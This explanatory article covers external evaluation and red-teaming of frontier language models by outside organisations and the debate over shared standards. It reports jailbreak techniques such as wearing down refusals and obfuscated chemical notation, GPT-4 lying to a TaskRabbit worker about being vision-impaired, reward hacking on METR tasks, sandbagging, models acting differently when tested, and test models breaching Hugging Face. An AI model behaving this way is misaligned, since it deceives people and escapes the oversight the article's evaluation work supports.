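# External evaluation of large language models by outside organisations

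## What is external evaluation of a language model, and what is it for?

In an external evaluation of a language model, people outside the company that made the model test it or examine the company's claims about its safety. A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large body of text and then generates text, including answers, essays, computer code and, in recent systems, commands that operate other software. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides whether to use or release it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. An external evaluator is any outside person or organisation that does the evaluation. Developers often use the term "third-party assessor" instead.

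Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as models no more than a year behind the best. Outside organisations test them because a model that writes good software may also help someone break into a network, and one that explains virology well may help someone misuse that knowledge.

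Developers choose whether to take part in external evaluation. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

### From training to release

In the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts text well. A later stage, post-training, refines the model for particular tasks. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific review, notes that developers increasingly use post-training to make models more capable. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Two checkpoints of the same model can differ considerably in what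 they can do, so a test result applies to the specific checkpoint the evaluator tested.

The developer also adds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters inputs and outputs, monitors use and closes the accounts of users who break its rules. Any one of these can fail, so developers layer them across training, deployment and later monitoring. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, calls this strategy "defence-in-depth". Safeguards make a model's abilities harder to measure, because a model that refuses a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it. Developers therefore sometimes produce a helpful-only model, which answers every request, including harmful ones.

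Harm can start before release, because a developer's own staff may already be using the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. After release, customers can use a model through an app or a programming interface (API), or download the weights if it is an open-weight model. Developers keep changing their products after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

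Outside organisations can evaluate a model at any of these points. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades developers on safety, that assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, tested the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also had access to a "railfree" version (the name implies one without the usual guardrails) and to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered internal use, in a pilot that Forkast reported included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. After release, anyone can use the public version without permission, and METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement.

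Outside tests have usually taken place shortly before public release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, arguing for testing during training, because a capable model with bad tendencies could do damage before any customer sees it. The article is about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. That incident and the failures OpenAI encountered in internal use support his view.

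### The kinds of work, and one invented model

Terminology in this field is loose. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true, "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or a company, and "assessment" for either or both. Many evaluators use "evaluation" more narrowly, for a planned test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. To illustrate the differences, suppose that a developer has trained a model named Larch, which writes software, plans laboratory work and can operate a computer for hours at a time. The developer has run its own tests and believes that Larch is safe to sell.

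Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that someone can fix or report the failure. For example, a red team tries to get a recipe for a nerve agent from Larch with every filter switched on, as customers will get it. The team might keep pressing over a long conversation until the model stops refusing, or write the compound in an unusual chemical notation that the filters miss. One success proves that the safeguards have a weakness, but a week without success proves much less, because the outcome depends on the testers' skill. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, accepts that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release.

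A capability evaluation measures how much of a break-in to a company network Larch could complete, whether or not the product would allow it, so Larch must be tested without its refusals. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training used to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that the same model may finish a long task with one set of tools and never finish it with a simpler set. A low score can therefore mean that Larch is weak, or that the evaluator gave it poor tools or too little computing time.

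Alignment evaluation examines what Larch tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. For example, if Larch can pass a programming test by editing the test, evaluators check how often it does so and whether its final report mentions the edit. They also look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. They often need the chain of thought to detect it, since the final answer may show no sign of it. Methods for evaluating alignment are less settled than those for capability, and OpenAI's playbook explicitly leaves open how outsiders should evaluate such tendencies.

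In expert probing, a specialist tries the model on problems from their own field and gives a structured judgement. A virologist might take Larch through a whole project and estimate how far a beginner could get with its advice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such a panel for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Experts invented their own biological scenarios, ran them on a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. These scores are the experts' guesses about how much novices would benefit. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming because the experts judge usefulness and do not attack particular safeguards.

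A methodology review may involve no new tests of the model. Suppose the developer's claim that Larch cannot help to build a biological weapon rests on a quiz about pathogens. The reviewer asks whether the quiz measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. OpenAI chose this kind of review for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, which it worried someone might retrain for harmful work. Few organisations outside the large developers could have repeated the expensive retraining experiments, so assessors spent several weeks examining OpenAI's methods and results. OpenAI changed its procedure after their comments, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined others. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a review on paper will still miss mistakes in how someone ran the test.

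A company audit examines Larch's developer rather than Larch itself. It verifies the developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public evidence. Suppose the developer states that only twenty employees can copy Larch's weights and that a safety committee can block the model's release. An auditor would check this by reading the access logs and the committee's minutes and interviewing staff. Brundage and colleagues argue for this wider scope on the ground that risk also comes from hardware, security and decision-making, even when a model is never released outside the company. By their demanding definition, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

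Incident investigation starts after something has gone wrong. If Larch deletes a customer's records during a trial, investigators want to know what led up to the deletion, whether it had happened before and whether something in training encouraged it. METR proposes to examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions, according to the summary in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026.

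The Frontier Model Forum classifies external evaluations by purpose. Outsiders may confirm the developer's own results, test its claims by different methods, or provide expertise and capacity that the developer lacks. Providing expertise can greatly improve the developer's tests, but it doesn't give the public an independent check on them. Readers of a system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, need to know which purpose an outsider served before giving weight to its involvement.

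### Who the evaluators are

The best-known groups are small, and most are non-profits (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It accepts free access from developers but no payment for its evaluations. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues aims that conflict with its developer's. SecureBio tests models' biological knowledge and skill, and Transluce studies how AI systems behave and how good developers' tests of them are.

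Among commercial firms, Irregular specialises in testing models' hacking ability and published an assessment of GPT-5, while Gray Swan red-teams models, including through open contests in which the public attacks them. Accenture, the consulting firm, became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September 2026. Its staff work inside Anthropic with almost the same access as employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which analyses models during training.

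The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) are government institutes that test models before release by agreement with developers. Both red-team the models as well as measuring them. CAISI broke into OpenAI's agent products, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, by chaining several weaknesses, and OpenAI credited the institute with new methods that drew on cybersecurity and machine learning.

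Academics do a large share of the published research, usually with no more access than a paying customer has. Rival developers own the necessary equipment and employ specialists, but they compete for customers with the companies whose models they evaluate. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, which Brundage and colleagues list among the promising early developments.

### The first trials, 2022–23

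In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4. They came from fields including nuclear risk, law, chemistry and education, and OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the selection leaned towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, took part and focused on whether the model could copy itself to new computers, gather money and other resources, and avoid shutdown.

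ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let the model run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. It then investigated whether this system, running on a cloud server with a little money and an account with a language-model API, could make more money and set up more copies of itself. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and installing an open-source language model on a new server. In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

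That exchange became famous, but ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. It had tested only early versions and could not fine-tune them (train them further for the tasks). OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require both the final version and fine-tuning by ARC. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 as launched completed three more tasks than the early version. The team still thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude anywhere near autonomous replication without fine-tuning.

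ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, ran trials on GPT-4 and Claude. METR has called these trials informal pilots or research collaborations, and has asked people not to describe them as an audit. The team worked under non-disclosure agreements and had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its results would influence the decision to release the models, and the team had less access than a proper evaluation needs.

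### Why bring in outsiders, and why doubt the result

The plainest reason for external evaluation is conflict of interest. A developer wants a capable product early but must also decide whether that product is too dangerous to sell, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off too soon. They write that excessive self-certification of the Boeing 737 MAX let commercial pressure override safety concerns. They also cite Enron, but that example weakens their case because Enron had outside auditors. An outsider who depends on the client for income or access may be little better placed than an employee to resist pressure, so evaluators also disagree about payment and control over publication.

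Outside evaluators may also find problems that a developer's own staff miss. People who have worked together on a model for a year share assumptions about how it can fail. Some relevant expertise is also scarce, and the Frontier Model Forum says that few people combine deep AI skill with expertise in biosecurity or cybersecurity. There is some evidence that outside testing helps. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American institutes that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release.

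External evaluation could also build public trust. Buyers, investors and insurers cannot each inspect a frontier model, but they could all rely on one credible examination. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to give careful developers a market advantage and to make insurance easier to obtain, at a time when some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether. This forecast is based on industries with long-established auditors, and it is less well supported than the claim that outsiders find faults.

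The first doubt about external evaluation is its cost. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that to run a realistic, hard test of a model's hacking ability, his team would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. The expense also falls unevenly if participation is voluntary, because careful developers pay for scrutiny that careless ones avoid.

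Developers worry more about leaks. An evaluator with a helpful-only model has access to what the safeguards are meant to keep from the public, and access to records may expose trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum would therefore give assessors only the information they need. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and hired security testers under strict terms. That comparison is fair for documents but weaker for a model that could itself do damage, because the evaluator's security then has to be as good as the developer's.

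The most serious objection to external evaluation is that it can give false reassurance. In April 2026, UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, a single attack that defeats the safeguards across many requests. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed this, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. UK AISI's test was useful because it found a real flaw, but anyone who heard only that a government body had tested GPT-5.5 would have been more confident in the model's safety than the evidence justified.

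Tests may also fail to predict behaviour in ordinary use. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real deployment and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to make results meaningful outside the test setting. He still thought they had some value, and he saw fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue any very long-term goal. Financial auditors call a version of this problem the expectations gap. The public takes an audit as a guarantee against fraud, but the auditor has promised far less. For that reason, Brundage and colleagues want every AI audit to carry a stated level of assurance.

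## Why have developers and researchers called for shared standards?

A standard for external evaluation sets out what an evaluator may see, how long it may take, what it must publish and who may pay for the work. In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), a paper on giving evaluators more than a model's inputs and outputs, noted that no universally recognised standards existed. That August, the Frontier Model Forum agreed in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), adding that assessors designed their studies so differently that their results were hard to compare. Evaluators, developers and governments have since published several full or partial standards, all of them voluntary and most of them first versions.

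### The case for common rules

Without common rules, a reader can't reliably compare two models' scores, because the difference may only reflect how much computing time each evaluator allowed. OpenAI cites tests of models that UK AISI ran using a simulated computer network. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 per cent, and it was still rising at the highest budget.

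Scoring rules affect results as much as budgets do. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model is likely to complete. It first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. METR's staff then found that the model had passed some tasks by reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. When they disqualified those passes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator whose rules allowed those passes could, in good faith, have published about double that figure for the same model.

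When testing is voluntary, careful developers also take on burdens that careless ones avoid, including delay. Suppose outside testing would delay Larch, the invented model, by four weeks. A rival that skips testing has those weeks to win Larch's customers, but if both companies wait, neither loses ground. Each may therefore prefer a rule for everyone and still refuse to go first. A voluntary standard doesn't remove this problem, because the rival can decline to follow it, but it gives customers, insurers and legislators something definite to demand. The pressure to comply has to come from them. Tech Policy Press notes, for instance, that the EU's Code of Practice outlines situations in which developers must obtain independent assessments.

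Evaluators also have to negotiate new terms with each developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists four matters that a contract should settle: the evaluator's access, its handling of sensitive information, its independence and its legal protection. On security alone, the two sides may have to agree whose laptops the evaluator will use, how long a session can last, who vets the staff and what happens to the evaluator's notes. A small non-profit that works with four developers must negotiate all this four times, with companies that have far larger legal departments. It also has a reason not to press too hard, since the developer can choose another evaluator or none. With common terms, the evaluator could cite an agreed rule rather than rely on the developer's goodwill.

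Finally, readers can't tell a thorough test from a token one. Larch's developer might write in its system card that outside experts tested the model and found no serious risk. That sentence would be true whether five specialists had spent a month with a helpful-only version or one contractor had spent an afternoon with the public app. Readers also need to know the terms of the work. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of METR's post about it. METR disclosed this in a note at the top of the post, but no common rule requires every evaluator to do the same.

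In 2026, the risk that a badly run test could affect people who have no part in it became another reason for shared standards. This risk had little place in the earlier debate, when a badly run test of an older model produced only a wrong number. During outside tests of hacking ability, including one by UK AISI, OpenAI's models reached the public internet and acted beyond the intended limits of the test. OpenAI responded that developers and evaluators together needed better standards for testing environments.

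### The calls from 2022 to 2024

In May 2022, Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University published *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses, and large language models are the best-known kind. The Stanford group objected that each developer was deciding alone what to release and to whom. Google had not released PaLM, OpenAI sold access through an API, Meta gave the weights of its largest OPT model to researchers who applied, and EleutherAI, a volunteer group, let anyone download its models.

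The group proposed a review board to handle requests from outside researchers, but no industry-wide board followed. Researchers would tell the board what they wanted to study, what access they needed and how they would control the risks, and the board would make a recommendation to the developer. Over time, these recommendations would have set precedents, so a researcher refused by one company could point to what another had allowed. The proposal's weakness was that the developer would still make the final decision.

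A few weeks later, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, three companies that sold access to language models, published joint practices for deploying them. They called on developers to publish and enforce rules of use, evaluate their models thoroughly, document known weaknesses such as bias, and share what they learned about misuse. They also wanted developers to build diverse teams and seek broad input. The agreement showed that competitors could publicly agree on safety measures. The practices did not include testing by outsiders, so a company could follow all of them using only its own staff to evaluate its models.

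In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House, the first of which was to have their models red-teamed both internally and externally. They also promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards, and within days Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. The commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available. Each company could choose its own red-teamers and decide how long they worked, what they saw and whether they could publish.

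In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, including firms from China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and France. Each promised to publish a framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. The wording on outside testing was loose. Companies would consider results from external evaluations "as appropriate", and would explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others took part in assessing risk. A company that involved no outsiders could keep the second promise by saying so, which would at least make their absence public.

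Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a joint Stanford, MIT and Princeton workshop called for standardised evaluation practices, legal protection for evaluators and better shared terminology. Promises to allow outside testing had by then become common among the large developers, but there was still no document setting out what a developer should provide to evaluators or what an evaluation report should contain.

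### The standards as they stand

The three documents that now come closest to filling that gap are from a body of developers, a group of evaluators and, most recently, a single developer.

The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report describes what its member companies do or have considered doing, and the Forum says it isn't prescribing standards. The report suggests that scrutiny should grow with risk. Many developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised extra safeguards. If a model is far below every threshold, the Forum thinks outsiders may only need to check selected results of the developer's own tests. If a model is near or past a threshold, outsiders might also run tests of their own design. The Forum wants assessors to prove that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any. Developers decide when to bring in assessors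 and how thorough their work is.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, published the evaluators' document, AEF-1. Transluce's notice for the public launch in San Diego, *AI Evaluator Forum*, announces a new standard for independent evaluations and lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, the RAND Corporation and others. Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of US CAISI and the standard's first-named author, was one of the speakers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives the standard's full title as *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* and dates version 1 to 4 December 2025.

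SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing of its public reports. The developer sees each report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but cannot remove poor results. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone cause harm. When it redacts anything, it tells readers whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

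OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 covers the quality of the test and recommends that every report begin with the claim the test was meant to support. An evaluator may want to find the most a model can do, compare two models under equal conditions, or see whether safeguards withstand attack, and each aim calls for a different set-up. The report should then describe the tasks, the exact system, the budget and the methods used to elicit the model's abilities. It should also explain how the evaluators checked for distortions, such as reward hacking, refusals or test answers the model had seen in training.

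The table compares the three on the points that evaluators and developers most often have to negotiate. The middle column shows how SecureBio applies the AEF-1 standard, and another member might apply it differently.

| | Frontier Model Forum, August 2025 | SecureBio, applying AEF-1 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Only the minimum information necessary, varying with the purpose. A version with limited safety training may help. | Tests a version as close as possible to the one customers will get. Also requests one without safety filters or safety training, and reports inadequate access publicly. | No minimum. OpenAI offers evaluators guidance on elicitation, and reasoning traces where they need them. |
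| **Time** | No set period, though reviews of a safety argument work best with enough time for thorough analysis. | No set period. Publishes the dates of access and the likely effect of any shortage. | No set period of access. Reports should give the time and computing budget of the test. |
| **Disclosure** | Clear documentation, comprehensive results and stated limitations, with no duty to publish. | Tests, settings, results and model versions, except for hazardous or proprietary details. | Claim, tasks, system, budget, elicitation and validity checks, subject to security and confidentiality. |
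| **Conflicts of interest** | Independence of judgement, with no rule on payment. | No payment that depends on results and no control by a developer. Discloses funding and other conflicts. | No clause. |

SecureBio's rules and OpenAI's hardly overlap. An evaluator could follow OpenAI's whole playbook without disclosing that the developer had paid for the work, or follow every rule on funding and publication but give the model such poor tools that the score meant little. A reader would need both kinds of information to judge a report. None of the three documents states how many days are too few for an evaluation, though SecureBio's practice lets readers see the dates and judge for themselves.

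Other groups have written narrower guidance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers' reports should disclose about chemical and biological tests: what each test measures, how the evaluators ran it and how the result informed a decision. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives evaluators similar advice, such as reporting uncertainty and withholding details that would enable misuse or spoil the test.

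Government institutes from nine countries and the EU have also begun to agree on methods. Their network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published its first guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, in July 2026. UK AISI expects such guidance to make evaluations easier to compare. The document covers only automated evaluations, in which software gives a model its tasks and collects the results, so it won't help readers judge a red team's work or an audit.

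### Arguments against standardisation

Some of the resistance to shared standards arises because evaluation methods are still changing. Not long ago, evaluators mostly typed a question, read the answer and graded it. Models now work through long tasks with software tools, and a standard based on the older procedure would miss much of what they can do. Even a well-chosen fixed procedure can understate a model's abilities. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better in long hacking tests when the surrounding software used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long session. If a standard required the same simple software for every model, the comparison would be fair, but GPT-5.5 would look weaker than it is.

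The usual reply is to standardise the conditions and reporting of evaluations, but not the methods. NIST, the US standards agency, is taking this approach in planning a general standard for testing AI. Because methods are changing so much, it intends to write a framework for choosing suitable tests rather than prescribe particular ones. Rules about money and publication depend even less on the state of the science. Even an evaluator with crude tests can disclose who paid it and refuse payment that depends on the result.

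This reply is persuasive, but it gives up part of the standards' purpose. If two evaluators disclose different token budgets, readers learn why the scores aren't comparable but still can't compare them. Comparison requires someone to fix a procedure and revise it openly, as METR does for its own measurements. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup. Reporting rules raise a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. When the government institutes discussed a common template for reports, UK AISI recorded that participants thought it could be useful but were unsure how flexible it should be, given the range of evaluations.

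A trial can sometimes show whether a method is ready to become a standard. The Frontier Model Forum has published version 1.0 of a framework for rating how serious a jailbreak is and invited public comments until 21 December 2026. It plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they don't, the framework isn't yet fit to be a standard.

Another worry is that large developers will write rules to suit themselves, and they have the opportunity to do so. When NIST asked for comments on its outline of a draft standard, the Frontier Model Forum asked for separate guidance for the most advanced models and referred the agency to the Forum's own reports, including the one on third-party assessment (*FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard*, 2025). OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it has helped to found the Appia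 Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors. It also lists eight other standards groups and industry bodies it takes part in, including the international committee on AI standards and NIST's own consortium. Few non-profit evaluators have enough staff to attend so many meetings. Google supported a proposal by RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, for common language and levels of access.

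The developers' documents give the worry some support. The Forum would limit outsiders to the minimum information necessary, and neither it nor OpenAI has a rule about payment. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding product. It has a sound reason, because a bare interface can make a model look less capable than it will be when customers use it, but the company being tested then supplies part of the software used to test it.

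Developers have to take part, because they know things about their models and their security that nobody else does. The best protection is for other people to write rules as well, as they did with AEF-1 and STREAM. People from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the research organisation GovAI wrote STREAM. They included Rishi Bommasani, who had helped to propose the review board in 2022. Evaluators also have interests of their own. They gain work and influence from rules that require more evaluation, and SecureBio is following a standard that it helped to write.

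Government involvement doesn't settle who shapes the standards either. NIST will hand its draft to the international standards bodies, and expects no more influence over the final text than any ordinary contributor. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines who defines the harms, tasks and scoring in joint testing by national institutes. Kenya took part in one exercise through access that the exercise provided, and the public record does not show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. The paper recommends that each participant lead the work on at least one category of harm or family of tasks. The same rule would suit a standards committee, because an evaluator gains little from a seat if it only comments on someone else's draft.

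The remaining objection is that a minimum can become a maximum. Suppose a standard requires two weeks of access, and Larch's developer had been planning to offer four. Its lawyers may ask why it should give more than the standard requires. If an evaluator asks to see the chain of thought, the developer may reply that the standard doesn't require it. A badly chosen minimum could leave the most open developers less open than before, while allowing every developer to claim compliance.

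Supporters of standards can answer that most evaluators have no minimum requirements to meet today, and that a standard can present its requirements as a starting point. SecureBio treats AEF-1 this way and adds its own practices, such as keeping a private set of tasks that no developer sees, so that it can detect whether a model has learned the shared ones. Standards can also have several levels. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. A developer that allows deeper scrutiny can claim a higher level, which gives it a reason to exceed the lowest. Public scores for developers' openness may have a similar effect.

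SecureBio's example is weaker evidence than it looks, because evaluators decide how strict to be with themselves, while developers control access and would be the ones to treat a minimum standard as a ceiling. SecureBio's practice of stating publicly when it had too little access to judge some aspect of a model is more useful. If other evaluators did the same, they could publicly criticise the minimum as inadequate even when a developer had met it. That would work only if evaluators could risk offending the companies that give them access.

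## How does external red-teaming work?

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers for its frontier releases since launching the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's procedure as of November 2024. The steps it lists are still a good guide to how a campaign runs, although software now carries out far more of the attacks.

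### Planning a campaign

A campaign begins with OpenAI's staff choosing which harms to investigate, because they have seen early test results and know where the new model is likely to be stronger. They also consider past problems and how people will probably use the product. Ideally, they write down for each area whom the model might harm, how, and through whose actions. For Larch, the invented model, they might ask whether someone with little training could use it to break into a hospital's network. The red-teamers can then widen the list or make it more specific. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to areas such as the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, while for DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. The first selection matters because it affects whom the company recruits. A team of chemists, for example, is unlikely to notice that Larch gives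 worse legal advice in Polish than in English.

Recruits may be individual specialists, academic groups or firms paid to attack AI systems. Ahmad and colleagues suggest considering testers' profession, education, gender, age, location and languages. OpenAI used four private red-teaming organisations for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, and drew on relationships from earlier launches, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Testers who return for several launches know the company's rules and safeguards, which helps them refine their attacks, but they may keep trying the kinds of attack that worked last time.

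Companies now also recruit red-teamers through public contests. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan claims to have more than 15,000 red-teamers and says it hand-picks its private testers from the top performers in its contests. This selects for skill at breaking models, but a contest winner may not recognise a dangerous error in medical advice or a slur in a regional dialect, so developers still need people with other kinds of knowledge. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that recruits may gain an unfair advantage in research or business by seeing a model before their competitors do.

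Next, the developer decides which version of the model the team will attack. A version without safeguards reveals the underlying risks early, but the findings may be out of date by the time the product is ready. A version with all its safeguards shows which weaknesses remain. Only the released product has every protection, including the closing of abusive accounts, but by then the public is using it. In a continuing collaboration on biological misuse, OpenAI gave UK AISI non-public prototypes of its safeguards and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the institute could test the others separately.

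The choice of interface affects what red-teamers find. With an API, they can send thousands of prompts automatically, while the ordinary app shows them what a customer would see. OpenAI has also built platforms where testers compare several answers side by side and respond to set questions about them. Testers also receive written instructions that describe the model, its known limits and existing safeguards, the priority areas for testing, and how to record results. Developers leave these instructions open when they want to discover unfamiliar risks, and specify the areas to test and the kinds of attacker to imitate when they want comparable results.

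### Probing, grading and repair

During the attack, each red-teamer records the prompts and answers, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for that rating. Recording was simple when a finding was one question and one answer, but it is harder when a model has worked through a long task with several tools. OpenAI therefore asked Astra's testers to submit every step of an attack so its staff can reproduce it.

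Red-teamers have to think like attackers and read harmful material. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups, and they call for mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. They don't estimate how often such harm occurs. Automation can reduce how much harmful material people must read, but people still have to decide the cases that software can't classify reliably.

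After the attack, OpenAI's staff decide whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the model broke it. If no policy covers it, they may write one or change how they want the model to behave. Red-teamers don't always agree with the result. According to OpenAI's system card, those who tested o1, an earlier OpenAI model, thought some answers that the company's policies discouraged would have been safer, particularly on health. They also sometimes preferred the refusals of an older model, GPT-4o, because those included fuller explanations. The developer has the final say in these disputes, so its count of failures partly reflects its own policies.

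Graders can also disagree because dangerous answers are hard to recognise. Ahmad and colleagues note that as models become more capable, people need more knowledge to judge their output. Someone without training in virology may rate a confident but useless answer as alarming and miss a dull one that would solve a real problem. In response to this kind of difficulty, the Frontier Model Forum plans to check whether assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

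Red-teaming results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. The four organisations that attacked Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack had to get help that the company's policies prohibit and leave the model able to do the task well, since a model that agrees to write malicious software but can no longer write working code is less dangerous. These criteria are sensible, but the testers may still have got prohibited answers through attacks that didn't meet them.

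SecureBio's test of Astra's biological safeguards shows that a stricter setting can also block legitimate users. The safeguarded model refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 99 per cent for Sol. The refusals include "soft" ones, in which the model replied but a panel of other models judged that it hadn't really answered, so a different panel might have produced different figures.

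When a tester reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, changes the safeguards and tests again. Ideally, an outsider then repeats the attack on the version that customers will get. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI could not do this for GPT-5.5 because the version it received had a configuration problem.

The last step is to turn the findings into tests that the developer can run on every later model. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many more prompts like those from its red-teamers. Another GPT-4 system then checked whether the product refused or sufficiently rewrote each prohibited request. Red-teamers testing GPT-4o noticed that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, so OpenAI built an automated test to detect this.

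A fixed set of attacks gives a biased comparison between old and new models. On one set of high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 per cent and Astra 97.3 per cent, with the production filters off for both. Attack programs had written the prompts to defeat OpenAI's earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI generated half the prompts with a program it had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise the attacks. A new attacker could still find an attack that neither program had tried.

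### Experts, contests, bounties and machines

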